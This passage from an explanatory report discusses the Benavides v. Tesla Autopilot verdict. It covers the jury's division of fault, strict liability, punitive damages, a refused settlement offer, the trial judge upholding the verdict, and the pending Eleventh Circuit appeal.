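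The percentages do not directly measure blame, however, because they had to add up to 100 and jurors had heard the evidence from both sides. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, notes that the plaintiffs relied only on strict liability. Under this rule, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not negligent.

The $200 million in punitive damages is closer to a judgement of blame, because Florida law reserves such damages for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The foundation argues that Tesla's conduct was nowhere near that bad, because Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla had tried to reduce misuse, and the jury found someone else mainly at fault. Whatever its force in Florida law, the last argument is morally weak, because McGee's larger share of the fault does not show how carefully Tesla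 designed its software.

The effect of these shares of fault also depends on who was hurt. Benavides Leon was a bystander, so Tesla had to pay even though the driver was mostly responsible. Marquette University Law School notes that if a driver had sued Tesla over his own injuries and the jury had divided fault the same way, he would have received nothing in most states.

Before the trial, the plaintiffs offered to settle for $60 million, but Tesla refused (Fortune, 2025). After the verdict, Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn it or reduce the award. She upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that has asked the court to set the verdict aside, lists the appeal as pending (*Benavides v. Tesla,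 Inc*, 2026).
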